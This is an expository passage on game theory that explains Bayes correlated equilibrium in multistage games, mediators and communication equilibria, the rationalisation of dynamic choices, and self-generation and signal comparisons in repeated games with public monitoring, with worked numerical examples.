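After signal l, player 2 knows that player 1 followed the coin but not how it landed. T and B are equally likely, so L and R both give player 2 an average payoff of 1, and player 2 is willing to play L. If the coin selects T, player 1 gets 2 by playing T but only 1 by playing B, because B would lead to signal r and player 2 would play R. If the coin selects B, player 1 plays B and gets 3, the highest payoff in the game. Player 1's average payoff is therefore 5/2.

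The signal works because it hides the first move but reveals disobedience. If player 2 saw the move itself, player 2 would answer every B with R, and player 1 could earn at most 2. Player 2 doesn't need to be indifferent between L and R. If the coin selects T with probability 0.51, player 2 strictly prefers L after l, and player 1 still earns 2.49.

Player 1 cannot get more than 5/2, whatever signals are added. Player 2 can always play R and get 1, so u₂ is at least 1 in any equilibrium. In each of the four cells of the payoff table, 2u₁ + u₂ is at most 6, so it is also at most 6 for any average of the cells' payoffs. Therefore u₁ ≤ (6 − 1)/2 = 5/2.

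### Why the mediator must act at every stage

A simpler approach, applying Bergemann and Morris's one-shot version of BCE to the players' complete strategies, misses some outcomes that added signals can support. Under this approach, the mediator recommends a strategy to each player at the start and gives no further advice. In the two-move game, player 2 sees nothing, so player 2's only strategies are L and R. The mediator can't change its advice to player 2 after player 1 moves, and player 1 earns 1 more from B than from T whichever strategy the mediator recommended to player 2. Player 1 therefore plays B, player 2 plays R, and the only possible payoffs are (1, 1). The approach misses even the outcome TL, which a designer can achieve by showing player 2 the first move.

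Makris and Renou identify a class of games in which recommending strategies at the start is enough. In these games, chance draws all the states and base signals at the start, although players may learn about them gradually, and everyone sees all past actions. A recommended strategy can then include an instruction such as "play L after T and R after B", because player 2 sees which action player 1 took. With imperfect monitoring, player 2 may not see that action, so the mediator has to supply this information when player 2 needs it.

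The previous section showed that only BR remains when player 2 moves first. The timing explains this too, because the mediator can't use player 2's action to punish player 1 once player 2 has taken it.

### Which choices can some information explain?

With a single player, an analyst who knows a person's payoffs, but not what the person knew at the time, can use the theorem to determine whether a rational person could have made the observed series of choices. De Oliveira and Lamba (2025), in *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, studied this problem for information that arrives in the same way whatever the person does. They call a sequence of choices rationalisable if, for some prior beliefs and some sequence of signals, an optimal strategy leads to it with positive probability.

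In one of their examples, a chief executive can invest in a project in two rounds, each costing 1. The project pays 4 if conditions are good and the executive invests in both rounds, and nothing otherwise. An executive who invests once and then pulls back loses 1 whatever the conditions, and would have done better not to invest at all. The choice may still have been sensible, because the executive may have had good news before the first round and bad news before the second.

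To show that no information could explain a sequence, an analyst needs a deviation rule D. Such a rule replaces each sequence a that the person might have intended with another, possibly random, sequence D(a). Its advice for today can depend on what the person intends to do today and has done before, but not on intentions for later. A sequence a* is truly dominated if some deviation rule satisfies

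u(D(a*), ω) > u(a*, ω) for every state ω, and

u(D(b), ω) ≥ u(b, ω) for every sequence b and every state ω.

De Oliveira and Lamba prove that a sequence is rationalisable if and only if it is not truly dominated. If a* is truly dominated, a person whose strategy sometimes leads to a* could apply the deviation rule to that strategy and earn more on average, whatever the signals. Conversely, they show that if every possible information structure allows a profitable deviation, then a single deviation rule is profitable under all of them.

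In the investment example, investing and then pulling back is not truly dominated. The executive can't avoid only the projects that will later be abandoned, because in the first round the executive doesn't yet know whether bad news will come. A valid deviation rule would also have to replace investing twice, which would lower the executive's payoff by 2 in the good state.

Other choices fail the test. Suppose a firm can bet on technology X or technology Y and earns 5 if it picks the better one and 3 if it doesn't. It can also wait before betting, but its payoff is then multiplied by δ < 1. Waiting earns at most 5δ, while tossing a coin and betting now earns 4 on average whichever technology is better. If δ is below 4/5, no information can justify waiting. If δ is at least 4/5, waiting makes sense for a firm that thinks the two technologies are equally likely to be better and expects to find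 out which is better.

Data on many decision-makers allow sharper tests. If the executives of many companies face the investment problem, at most two-thirds of them can rationally invest and then pull back. Those who pull back lose 1 each and those who invest twice gain at most 2, so if more than two-thirds pulled back, the average payoff from starting a project would be negative. This test requires the executives' information to be independent, because if they all read the same good news and then the same bad news, all of them could rationally pull back.

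### When information depends on what the person does

De Oliveira and Lamba's assumption fits a person waiting for news about a fixed fact, but not signals about past actions, which have to depend on those actions. Makris and Renou use their theorem to drop the assumption, and the following example shows the difference this makes. A person chooses left, centre or right twice, and the total payoff is the sum over the two periods.

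| State | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ω | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ω′ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The person receives the payoffs only at the end, since the payoff from centre would otherwise reveal the state. Suppose the analyst sees left followed by centre. If signals don't depend on actions, this sequence is truly dominated. In the first period, the person could have tossed a coin between centre and right, which earns 1/2 on average in either state. The person would have had the same information in the second period, and so could have kept the rest of the plan.

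Now suppose the person learns the state after choosing left in the first period and learns nothing otherwise. If they think the two states are equally likely, starting with left lowers their expected first-period payoff by 1/2. They are then sure to choose correctly in the second period, which raises their expected payoff in that period from 1/2 to 1. The total is 1 either way, so choosing left is optimal, and they then choose centre whenever the state is ω.

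The two plans earn the same payoff in this example only because the states are equally likely. If the person thought that ω had probability 0.6, choosing centre twice would earn 1.2, which is more than starting with left would earn. The idea still holds in a wider range of cases than this exact tie, however. If the second period's payoffs counted double, starting with left would earn 2, while the best plan without information would earn three times the probability of the more likely state. Left would then be strictly better whenever that probability was below 2/3.

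When signals can respond to actions, Makris and Renou replace true dominance with sure dominance. A sequence a* is surely dominated if the person has a plan for disobeying that earns strictly more than a* when the mediator would have recommended a* to an obedient person, and at least as much as any other sequence a when the mediator would have recommended a. The plan must do this in every state, whatever the mediator recommends after the first act of disobedience. A sequence is rationalisable by some expansion if and only if it is not surely dominated.

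Every surely dominated sequence is truly dominated, because the recommendations after a deviation might be the ones the person would have received anyway. Left followed by centre is truly dominated but not surely dominated. Someone who follows the recommendations earns 1 in state ω, through left and then centre, and 1 in state ω′, through left and then right, for a total of 2. After deviating, the person may get no useful information, and a choice made without information earns at most 1 per period, summed across the two states. Any plan then earns a total of at most 2 over both periods, so none can do strictly better in ω without doing worse in ω′.

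De Oliveira and Lamba acknowledge this extension and describe the corresponding changes to their tests for whole populations as open questions.

### From a game to its set of outcomes

The method for finding every supportable outcome has six steps:

1. Write down the base game, including the order of moves, the states, the payoffs and the signals that players certainly have.
2. Let a mediator recommend actions at every stage, and treat the probabilities of its recommendations as the unknowns.
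3. List each player's possible deviations and write one obedience inequality for each. Deterministic deviations are enough, because a random one is an average of them.
4. Find all the probabilities that satisfy every inequality. For a bound on a price or a payoff, look for its highest or lowest value within this set.
5. Turn the chosen solution into signals by telling each player the recommended action at each stage.
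6. If only some kinds of signals are available, such as public ones, treat the result as an upper bound and check whether those signals can reach it.

Makris and Renou let the mediator choose at random among complete plans, each of which specifies a recommendation for every possible past. For a fixed deviation, the expected payoffs from obeying and deviating are both linear in the probabilities of these plans, so the obedience inequality is linear too. They use plans instead of the stage-by-stage probabilities μₜ because the probability of a whole history is a product of the μₜ, which would make the inequality nonlinear. Since there are finitely many plans and deterministic deviations, finding the best BCE is a linear program, which computers solve routinely.

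De Oliveira and Lamba solve the opposite problem, also with a linear program. They hold the observed choices fixed and search for the deviation rule with the largest gain. If that gain is positive, no signals of the kind they allow can explain the choices.

A direct calculation can be impractical because there are so many complete plans. In the C, D, P game, a plan recommends one of nine action profiles in the first round, then one for each of the 18 combinations of the nine first-round profiles and two public signals. Even with only two rounds, this gives 9¹⁹ plans, more than a billion billion.

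Some reasoning about the game makes the calculation much smaller. Suppose we want to find the most Row could earn in the C, D, P game under any additional signals. The second round must end in DD or PP, as before. The mediator can therefore offer each player 3 in that round for obeying in the first and 1 after a deviation, so a player obeys in the first round if disobeying would gain at most 2 there.

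Row earns most in the first round when Row plays D and Column plays C. Column would gain 1 by switching from C to D if Row plays C, and 3 if Row plays D. If Row plays D with probability x, Column's expected gain is 1 + 2x, which is at most 2 when x is at most 1/2. The best rule for Row therefore always recommends C to Column and recommends C and D to Row with equal probability. Row then earns 4.5 + 3 = 7.5 and Column earns 2 + 3 = 5. Row has no reason to disobey a recommendation of C, since switching to D would gain only 1. Row cannot do better if Column sometimes plays D or P in the first round, because Row earns at most 3 in that round when Column does so.

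If the players saw all past actions and received no private recommendations, Row could earn no more than 7. Column would not play C if Row were certain to play D, because the gain of 3 from switching would exceed the largest possible punishment. If Row chose at random between C and D, Row would have to be willing to play C, which gives Row at most 4 + 3 = 7. To reach 7.5, Row needs a private coin toss before the first round, and both players need a report before the second round of only whether anyone disobeyed.

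## Comparing the result with correlated and communication equilibrium

A Bayes correlated equilibrium relies on a mediator who knows everything and can advise the players at every stage. Game theorists had earlier studied mediators who know less or can advise the players less often. Comparing these mediators shows which outcomes depend on what the mediator knows and which depend only on the timing of its advice.

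### Mediators who know less or speak earlier

The simplest mediator learns nothing about how the game is played. Before the first move, it draws a complete strategy for each player and recommends it to that player privately. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, call the result a strategic-form correlated equilibrium. It is Aumann's correlated equilibrium with complete strategies in place of single actions.

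A mediator can help by speaking later, even if it learns nothing in the meantime. Forges and Ray illustrate this with a game by Roger Myerson. Player 1 first chooses "out", which ends the game with a payoff of 3 for each player, or "in". If player 1 chooses "in", player 2 sees this, and they play the simultaneous-move game in the following table.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |
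| Bottom | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

If the mediator gives all its advice at the start, player 1 never obeys a recommendation to go in and then play top, which earns at most 2. Player 2 therefore never gets 7 and can't expect more than 3. If the mediator instead waits until player 1 has gone in, and then publicly tosses a fair coin to choose between top-right and bottom-left, both players expect 4.5. Player 1 prefers this to the 3 from staying out. A biased coin could give player 2 as much as 6. The coin reveals nothing about the game, but it works because player 1 has to decide whether to go in before seeing the result.

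Françoise Forges defined the matching concept, autonomous correlated equilibrium, in 1986. The mediator sends private messages at every stage but knows only its own earlier messages. Bernhard von Stengel and Forges introduced extensive-form correlated equilibrium in 2008. In this concept, the mediator draws complete strategies at the start but reveals each recommended action only when the player has to act. Some earlier papers use "extensive-form correlated equilibrium" for the autonomous kind.

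In a communication equilibrium, the players also report to the mediator at every stage, and the mediator can use one player's report when advising another. It must then be optimal for each player to report honestly as well as to follow the mediator's advice.

| Concept | What the mediator knows | When it speaks and what it recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic-form correlated equilibrium | Nothing about play | Once, at the start: a complete strategy |
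| Autonomous correlated equilibrium | Its own earlier messages | At every stage: a plan for that stage |
| Extensive-form correlated equilibrium | The strategies it drew, and which decision a player has reached | At each decision: an action |
| Communication equilibrium | What the players report | At every stage: an action |
| BCE of a one-shot game | The state and the base signals | Once: an action |
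| BCE of a multistage game | Everything that has happened | At every stage: an action |

For any given base game, most of these concepts form a chain, in which each set of outcomes contains the one before:

Bayes–Nash ⊆ strategic-form correlated ⊆ autonomous correlated ⊆ communication ⊆ Bayes correlated.

A mediator later in the chain can always imitate an earlier one by ignoring what it knows or by speaking sooner. BCE also contains extensive-form correlated equilibrium, which has no clear place in the chain. The mediator in extensive-form correlated equilibrium can't use one player's information to advise another, as it could in communication equilibrium, but players can't get different advice by lying about what they have seen.

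### Why reports can't replace observation

The last inclusion in the chain is strict in the two-move game, where signals can raise player 1's payoff to 5/2. In the 2021 version of their paper, Makris and Renou show that the game's only communication equilibrium outcome is B followed by R, which gives each player a payoff of 1.

Suppose the mediator recommends T to player 1. Only player 1 knows which action they took, so the mediator has to ask them. If player 1 plays B but reports T, the mediator gives player 2 the same advice as if player 1 had played T. Player 1 earns exactly 1 more from B than from T whether player 2 plays L or R, so player 1 never plays T. Player 2 knows this and plays R.

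The omniscient mediator prevents this by seeing B and recommending R. Communication alone is limited because, as Renault and Tomala (2011) describe in *General properties of long-run supergames*, a player can send a message about the action just taken but can't prove it. A third person who saw the action and had no stake in the result would be enough to restore the threat. The dummy player in Makris and Renou's proof has this role, so a BCE is a communication equilibrium of the game with an added player who sees everything and has no stake in the result.

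The extensive-form mediator can't support T either. Player 2 has the same information after T as after B, so the action the mediator has drawn for player 2 is the same in both cases.

### When the differences disappear

Under perfect monitoring, the players see every action, so the mediator doesn't need to. For example, in the C, D, P game, the rule that gives Row 7.5 has Row secretly mix C and D, and only disobedience leads to PP. An autonomous mediator, which observes nothing, can carry out this rule by announcing after the first round what it had recommended. The players compare the announcement with the actions they saw, so both know whether to play DD or PP.

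Eilon Solan proved a general result of this kind in 2001 for stochastic games, in which a state changes over time in response to the players' actions. As Makris and Renou report, he showed that if players see all past actions and all past and current states, an omniscient mediator can support exactly the payoffs of extensive-form correlated equilibrium. According to Forges and Ray, Solan used that term for the autonomous concept.

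The equivalence does not hold when actions are hidden. In the two-move game, the mediator could announce that it had recommended T, but player 2 would not observe an action to compare with the announcement.

The mediator's timing still matters under perfect monitoring. If the C, D, P mediator gave complete strategies at the start, Column's strategy would have to include an instruction such as "play D if Row chose D, and P if Row chose C". Column would then know that Row was going to play D, and no second-round punishment would be harsh enough to keep Column playing C.

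Makris and Renou claim that recommending strategies at the start is enough when chance draws all the states and base signals at the start and everyone sees past actions. The same problem undermines this claim. Their construction first draws a list of recommendations, one for every possible past, and then gives each player their part of the list as a strategy.

Myerson's game is a counterexample. It has no hidden states or actions, yet late advice can give each player a payoff of 4.5, while early advice can give player 2 at most 3. The construction produces the right play if everyone obeys, but players learn their later recommendations too soon and may then prefer to disobey. Under these conditions, the mediator can draw the whole list of recommendations at the start but must still reveal it stage by stage.

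### More known signals, fewer possible outcomes

An analyst may learn that the players have a signal that was missing from the base game. Let Γ be the original base game and Γ′ the expansion that includes the newly discovered signals m. If we add further signals m′ to Γ′, the result is also an expansion of Γ, one that adds the pair (m, m′). Its kernel is the product of the two kernels:

ξₜ(mₜ | hᵗ, mᵗ⁻¹, ωᵗ) × ξ′ₜ(m′ₜ | hᵗ, mᵗ, m′ᵗ⁻¹, ωᵗ).

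Every expansion of Γ′ is therefore an expansion of Γ. By the main theorem, and comparing only the states, base signals and actions of the original game,

BCE(Γ′) ⊆ BCE(Γ).

We can also see this from the obedience constraints. In Γ, the mediator can draw m itself and keep it secret, so a player only has to be willing to obey on average over the possible values of m. In Γ′, the players know their own parts of m and must be willing to obey given what they have seen. For one-shot games, *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) defines an order on information structures, called individual sufficiency, under which more information shrinks the set of BCE.

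Makris and Renou compare two such base games in bargaining. A seller names a price, and a buyer accepts or refuses. Suppose the object costs the seller nothing and is worth 2 or 6 to the buyer with equal probability. If the analyst assumes no initial information about the value, the seller's expected payoff can fall to just under 2. In the equilibrium with that payoff, the buyer refuses any price of 2 or more, which is reasonable if the buyer takes an unexpected price to mean that the object is worth only 2.

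If the analyst learns that the buyer knows the value, this equilibrium disappears, because a buyer who knows that the object is worth 6 accepts any price below 6. The seller can therefore ask for just under 6, sell half the time and earn about 3. No further signals can push the seller's payoff below that. Because the object is worth 4 on average, the most the buyer can expect to gain falls from about 2 to about 1.

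Better base signals shrink the set of BCE, which is consistent with theorems such as Kandori's, in which a better signal expands the set of equilibrium payoffs. Those theorems compare players who have exactly one signal with players who have exactly another, while BCE describes players who have at least the base signals and perhaps more. The two-move game shows both effects.

| | Player 2 has exactly this information | Player 2 has at least this information |
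|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the first move | BR only; player 1 gets 1 | Everything in the BCE set; player 1 gets up to 5/2 |
| The first move | TL or BR; player 1 gets up to 2 | TL, BR or a lottery between them; player 1 gets up to 2 |

From the top row to the bottom, the set grows in the middle column and shrinks in the right-hand column. The top right cell already includes TL, because a signal that reveals the first move is one of the signals that can be added when player 2 would otherwise see nothing. The bottom row excludes outcomes such as BL, which require player 2 to be unsure what player 1 did.

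Better monitoring in the base game need not remove the best payoffs from the set of BCE outcomes. In the C, D, P game, for example, Row can earn 7.5 whether the base game has no signals or perfect monitoring.

Extra information can enlarge the set of communication equilibrium outcomes, the opposite of its effect on BCE. When player 2 sees the first move, TL becomes a communication equilibrium outcome. Better-informed players are harder for a mediator to persuade, but they can also tell the mediator more, and this benefit may outweigh the loss when the mediator depends on reports.

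### When the players talk to each other

Players can often create extra signals without a designer by talking to one another. Economists call a message "cheap talk" if sending it does not directly affect payoffs and nobody can verify it. Such messages can support cooperation when the players' private signals let them check one another's statements.

Suppose that after the first round of the C, D, P game each player privately sees the number 1, 2 or 3. After CC, both see the same number, and each number is equally likely. After any other pair of actions, each player's number is drawn independently with the same probabilities. Each number is equally likely whatever the players did, so a player learns nothing about the opponent's action from their own number alone.

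If the players can't talk, neither will play C. A player who switches from C to D gains at least 1 in the first round, and the switch doesn't change the probabilities of the opponent's number, so the opponent is no more likely to play P. The best they can do is play DD twice, for 6 each. An autonomous mediator could not help, because it can't learn the numbers.

Now suppose both players announce their numbers simultaneously before the second round, then play DD if the announcements match and PP if they don't. A player who has cooperated expects the opponent to announce the same number, so that player earns 3 in the second round by being honest and 1 by lying. If a player switches to D, the announcements match only a third of the time, whatever the deviator says. The deviator expects 5 + (1/3) × 3 + (2/3) × 1, or about 6.67, which is less than the 7 from cooperating. Each player therefore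 earns 7 when they can talk, compared with 6 when they can't.

This example depends on the two numbers matching. If the players' private signals were unrelated and a report of bad news led to PP, nobody would report bad news, because doing so would lower the reporter's payoff by 2.

*Communication and cooperation in repeated games* (Awaya and Krishna, 2019) proves a general bound on what players can achieve under private monitoring without communication. Every Nash equilibrium payoff of the repeated game is then an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium payoff of the stage game, where ε depends on the discount factor and the quality of the monitoring. Coarse correlated equilibrium is a looser form of correlated equilibrium in which each player must accept or reject the mediator's plan before hearing any recommendation. A player who rejects it picks one action while the others follow the plan. In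 an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium, nobody can gain more than ε by rejecting.

Suppose a player switches permanently to one action. If the other players' private signals hardly change, the others keep playing almost as before, so the player earns roughly what that action earns against their usual play. In equilibrium, this can't be much more than the player was already earning, unless the player is patient enough for slow detection to matter.

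In the C, D, P stage game, a player who always plays D gains at least 1 whenever they would otherwise have played C. CC is the only pair of actions with a joint payoff above 6. Together, these facts limit players who can't talk to an average of at most 3 + ε each. If ε is 0.1, that limit is 3.1, far below the 4 each would earn from permanent cooperation.

Awaya and Krishna then identify conditions under which cheap talk allows nearly efficient payoffs beyond this limit. In their model, cooperation requires communication. An analyst who treated the private signals as the players' only information would therefore rule out cartels that work by exchanging sales reports.

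The BCE set already includes every outcome that such talk can support. A mediator could pass on the players' messages, so each of these outcomes is a communication equilibrium outcome and hence a BCE outcome. Makris and Renou also prove that the communication equilibria of all expansions together give the same set as BCE, so allowing talk in addition to extra signals adds no outcomes.

When the analyst knows that the players get information only from their base signals and each other, communication equilibrium gives a smaller set that still contains every Nash equilibrium payoff. Renault and Tomala characterise the communication equilibrium payoffs of very long repeated games for any stage game and signals. In 2011 they described the result as the tightest upper bound on Nash equilibrium payoffs known to hold in full generality.

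### The cost of finding the best equilibrium

In a one-shot game with a payoff table, linear programming finds the best correlated equilibrium quickly, while finding the best Nash equilibrium is hard. Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, show that this order of difficulty can reverse when players move over time. They ask whether some equilibrium gives the players a total payoff above a chosen threshold, in game trees that may include chance moves and where the number of players can vary.

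The problem is NP-complete for extensive-form correlated equilibrium, so a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but no known method always finds one quickly. For Nash equilibrium, it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. For strategic-form correlated equilibrium, it is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe that such problems can be harder than the other two.

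The difficulty comes from giving all the advice at the start. In the game that Cheval and colleagues construct, any best strategic-form equilibrium must randomise over a number of strategy profiles that grows exponentially with the size of the tree. When the mediator reveals its advice one decision at a time, the best equilibrium has a much shorter description. With two players and no chance moves, a computer can find the best extensive-form correlated equilibrium in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the tree's size.

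Even a polynomial-time method can be too slow for a repeated game, because the game tree grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Ten rounds of the C, D, P game with a two-valued public signal can unfold in about 1.8 trillion ways.

In *Action Recommendations for Sequentially Rational Strategic Agents*, Sun and Nayyar (2026) avoid this growth in games where the designer and the players all see the current state and the whole past. Their algorithm works backward from the last stage. At each stage, it solves one linear program per state to find the recommendations that are best for the designer among those the players will obey, then uses the resulting payoffs to solve the stage before. The recommendations depend only on the current state, and Sun and Nayyar state that this restriction does not reduce the designer's payoff.

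The C, D, P game under perfect monitoring shows that letting recommendations depend only on the state can lower payoffs. The game has only one state, so the second-round recommendation must be the same whatever happened in the first round. A designer who wants the highest joint payoff recommends DD in the second round, so nobody plays C in the first, and each player earns 6. If the designer could recommend PP after a deviation, each would earn 7, and the players would be willing to obey after every history.

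Recording deviations in the state would not solve the problem, because the last linear program would still choose DD after a deviation. The algorithm keeps only the designer's favourite continuation at each stage, so it discards the threats that make earlier cooperation possible. To find the best equilibrium of a repeated game, a backward calculation must keep every continuation payoff that players would accept, including the bad ones.

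## Working out the effect of sharper public signals

The BCE set contains every outcome that some added signals could support, but an analyst often needs to know the effect of one particular change. Suppose a trade journal starts publishing more accurate market data that every firm in a cartel reads. To find out whether the cartel benefits, the analyst has to compare the equilibria under the old and new data. When the game has no fixed end and everyone sees the same signal, this comparison reduces to a problem about a single round.

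The usual solution concept here is perfect public equilibrium (PPE), in which players' actions depend only on the public signals and their strategies form a Nash equilibrium after every public history. *Repeated Games II* (Levin, 2006) explains that the game remaining after any history is the same as the game at the start, because everyone knows the public history and nobody acts on private information. The set of PPE payoffs, E(δ), is therefore the same in every round. A player whose opponents use public strategies gains nothing by using private information. *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with imperfect public monitoring* (2024) notes that if players never randomise, letting their actions depend on private histories adds no equilibrium payoffs.

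### Splitting a payoff into today and tomorrow

*Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti, 1990) studies payoffs instead of strategies. It splits each equilibrium payoff into what a player earns today and a continuation payoff for each signal that might follow. Levin compares this to an employer who motivates a worker by promising rewards for good results. In a repeated game, however, no court enforces the promises, so each promised payoff must be an equilibrium payoff of the game that follows.

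Let W be a set of payoff combinations that the players may promise one another. The operator B turns W into the set B(W) of payoffs that such promises can support today. A combination v belongs to B(W) if there is an action profile α, possibly random, and a promise w(y) in W for every signal y, such that for every player i

vᵢ = (1 − δ)uᵢ(α) + δ Σ p(y | α) wᵢ(y), and

vᵢ ≥ (1 − δ)uᵢ(aᵢ′, α₋ᵢ) + δ Σ p(y | aᵢ′, α₋ᵢ) wᵢ(y) for every alternative action aᵢ′.

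The first line says that today's payoff and the promises add up to v. The second says that nobody gains by deviating today.

A set W is self-generating if W ⊆ B(W), meaning that promises from W can support every payoff in W. Every payoff in a bounded self-generating set is a PPE payoff. To see why, take a payoff v in W and let the players choose the actions that support it. After the signal y, the promised payoff w(y) is also in W, so the players can support it in the same way, and so on in every later round. The payoffs promised after k rounds have weight δᵏ in the total, and since W is bounded, their contribution shrinks to zero as k grows.

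That last step needs W to be bounded, which Levin's statement of the result omits. If W could be unbounded, players who earn 0 in every round could support a payoff of 10 by promising 10/δ from the next round, then 10/δ² from the one after, and so on, without ever delivering it. The set of all real numbers satisfies W ⊆ B(W) in this way. Kim (2019), in *Comparison of information structures in stochastic games with imperfect public monitoring*, uses boundedness at this step of the proof.

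The set E(δ) is self-generating too, because every PPE consists of play today followed by a PPE from tomorrow. It is therefore the largest bounded set that satisfies W = B(W). An analyst can compute it by starting with a set that contains every feasible payoff and applying B repeatedly, which removes the payoffs that no credible promises can support.

### A noisy prisoner's dilemma

Two players play an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the cooperator gets −0.5, so the gain from defecting on a cooperator is g = 0.5. A public signal is good with probability p after mutual cooperation and q after one defection. The payoffs here are half those from working and shirking in Wolitzky's partnership game, so the formula below is half of the one in the first section.

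The easiest equilibria to compute are strongly symmetric, which means that both players choose the same action after every public history. Suppose also that they can use a public lottery but don't randomise individually. Their continuation payoffs are then equal and lie between 0, the payoff from defecting for ever, and v, the best strongly symmetric payoff.

To support cooperation at the lowest cost, the players promise v after a good signal and v − x after a bad one. A defection gains (1 − δ)g today and makes the bad signal more likely by p − q, which costs the defector δ(p − q)x. The smallest x that deters it is

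x = (1 − δ)g / [δ(p − q)].

Players who cooperate still see a bad signal with probability 1 − p, so their payoff satisfies

v = (1 − δ) + δ[v − (1 − p)x].

Substituting for x and solving gives

v = 1 − g(1 − p)/(p − q).

The payoff promised after a bad signal can't be below 0, so x can be at most v. This holds when δ is at least g / (gp + p − q).

The blunt signal has p = 0.9, the sharp signal has p = 0.95, and both have q = 0.5.

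| | Blunt signal | Sharp signal |
|---|---|---|
| Best payoff, v | 0.875 | 0.944 |
| Lowest δ that supports it | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Fall in payoff after a bad signal, x, when δ = 0.8 | 0.3125 | 0.278 |

With the blunt signal and δ = 0.8, the players hold a public lottery after each bad signal. With probability 0.3125/0.875, or about 0.36, they defect forever, and otherwise they carry on as if the signal had been good. These promises are called "bang-bang" because both outcomes are extreme points of the payoff set. Pearce and colleagues prove that such promises are enough for a broad class of games, which greatly reduces the number of equilibria to consider.

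Applying B repeatedly gives the same answer. If the players could promise anything from 0 to m, the highest payoff they could support would be (1 − δ) × 0.875 + δm, provided that m is at least x. Starting from m = 1 with δ = 0.8, this gives 0.975, then 0.955, then 0.939, and the sequence approaches 0.875. With δ = 0.58, x is about 0.905. The top of the range falls from 1 to 0.948, 0.917 and then 0.899, which is below x, so no available promise deters defection and the range collapses to 0. With the sharp signal, the players can earn 0.944 at the same δ.

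Pearce and colleagues show that the payoff set never shrinks as δ rises but, as in the partnership game, patience beyond the threshold doesn't raise v. More patient players need a smaller x, yet they also face a bad signal in more of the rounds that matter to them, and the two effects cancel. What counts is how strongly the bad signal points to a defection. Let L = (1 − q)/(1 − p) be the number of times more likely a bad signal is after a defection than after cooperation. The formula then becomes

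v = 1 − g/(L − 1).

L is 5 for the blunt signal and 10 for the sharp one.

Levin analyses a simpler plan without a lottery, in which the players cooperate after a good signal and defect after a bad one. Suppose the blunt signal is good with probability 0.3 after mutual defection, so the players eventually return to cooperation. When δ = 0.8, this plan gives them 0.846 from a cooperative round onwards. This is less than 0.875 because they lose 0.385 after a bad signal, more than the 0.3125 needed to deter defection.

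Treating the players unequally doesn't help either, because the bad signal is equally likely whichever player defected. It has to lower both players' continuation payoffs by x, so neither can receive what the other loses. Kim and Obara (2025), in *Asymptotic Value of Monitoring Structures in Stochastic Games*, consider a signal that is wrong with probability η, so p = 1 − η and q = η. The highest joint payoff that very patient players can support with mutual cooperation is then 2 − 2ηg/(1 − 2η), twice the strongly symmetric formula.

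### Why a sharper public signal can't shrink the set

Someone who sees the sharp signal could produce the blunt one by reversing what they see with probability 1/18. After cooperation, the result is good with probability 0.95 × 17/18 + 0.05 × 1/18 = 0.9. After one defection, it is good with probability 0.5, as before. The blunt signal is therefore a garbling of the sharp one, provided the same noise also produces the blunt signal's probability after mutual defection. If the blunt signal is good with probability 0.3 after mutual defection, the sharp one must be good with probability 0.275.

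Kandori's theorem therefore applies to the two signals, so at any fixed δ the better signal supports every payoff that the worse one does. Kim and Obara prove the theorem in a few lines using self-generation.

Let p be the less informative monitoring structure and p′ the more informative one. Some noise φ satisfies

p(y | a) = Σ φ(y | y′) p′(y′ | a), summed over y′, for every action profile a.

Take any payoff v that is an equilibrium payoff under p, with promises w(y). Under p′, let the players promise

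w′(y′) = Σ φ(y | y′) w(y), summed over y.

In effect, they add the noise to the promises instead of to the signal. For every action profile, the expected promise is the same as before:

Σ p′(y′ | a) w′(y′) = Σ p(y | a) w(y).

This holds after a deviation as well as after obedience, so the players earn the same payoff and have the same incentives. Each w′(y′) is an average of old equilibrium payoffs. If a public lottery makes the old payoff set convex, w′(y′) belongs to it. The old set is therefore self-generating under the new signal, so every payoff in it is still an equilibrium payoff.

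The prisoner's dilemma also shows where the improvement comes from. When δ = 0.8, the promises under the blunt signal are 0.875 and 0.5625. Adding the noise changes them to 0.858 after a good sharp signal and 0.580 after a bad one. Their difference, 0.278, is exactly what the sharp signal requires. But the players no longer need to give up 0.017 after a good signal. If they raise both promises by this much in every round, their payoff rises by 0.8 × 0.0174/0.2 ≈ 0.069, from 0.875 to 0.944.

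Adding a public signal always improves information in Blackwell's sense, because a garbling can discard the extra signal. It therefore never removes a PPE payoff from a repeated game. Suppose the players see two independent copies of the blunt signal. Two bad results are 25 times as likely after a defection as after cooperation, so players who punish only after two bad results can earn 1 − 0.5/24, or about 0.979, if δ is at least 0.68. With three copies and enough patience, they can earn 0.996.

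The theorem assumes that expected stage-game payoffs stay the same when the signal changes. It also assumes that everyone sees the signal, since an extra private signal can remove equilibria. Kandori's original version covers pure-strategy sequential equilibria with continuously distributed signals, for which the payoff set is convex without a lottery. That version also assumes that every signal can occur after any actions, so, as Kim notes, pure-strategy sequential equilibria and pure-strategy PPE have the same set of payoffs. With a finite number of signals, a public lottery makes the payoff set convex, and the proof also covers players who randomise, as long as they use public strategies.

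Kandori and Obara (2006), in *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited*, find that players can sometimes make better use of the same public signals with private strategies, as in Mailath and colleagues' games. These strategies depend on a player's own past actions as well as the signals. A player who secretly defected knows more about what a bad signal means than someone who sees only the signal. In Kandori and Obara (2003), *Less is More*, the payoff set of a repeated prisoner's dilemma expands and approaches full efficiency as the public signal becomes less sensitive to the players' actions. This doesn't contradict Kandori's theorem because, as Kim points out, *Less is More* uses "less informative" in a different sense from Blackwell's.

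### When the game itself changes from round to round

Kim shows that better monitoring in a stochastic game can support a smaller payoff set when monitoring structures are ranked by what Kim calls joint garbling. This is ordinary Blackwell garbling with the new state and the public signal treated as one signal. One structure is a joint garbling of another if adding noise to the second structure's combined signal produces the first. Combining the two seems natural because players may learn about past actions from the new state, such as the level of demand.

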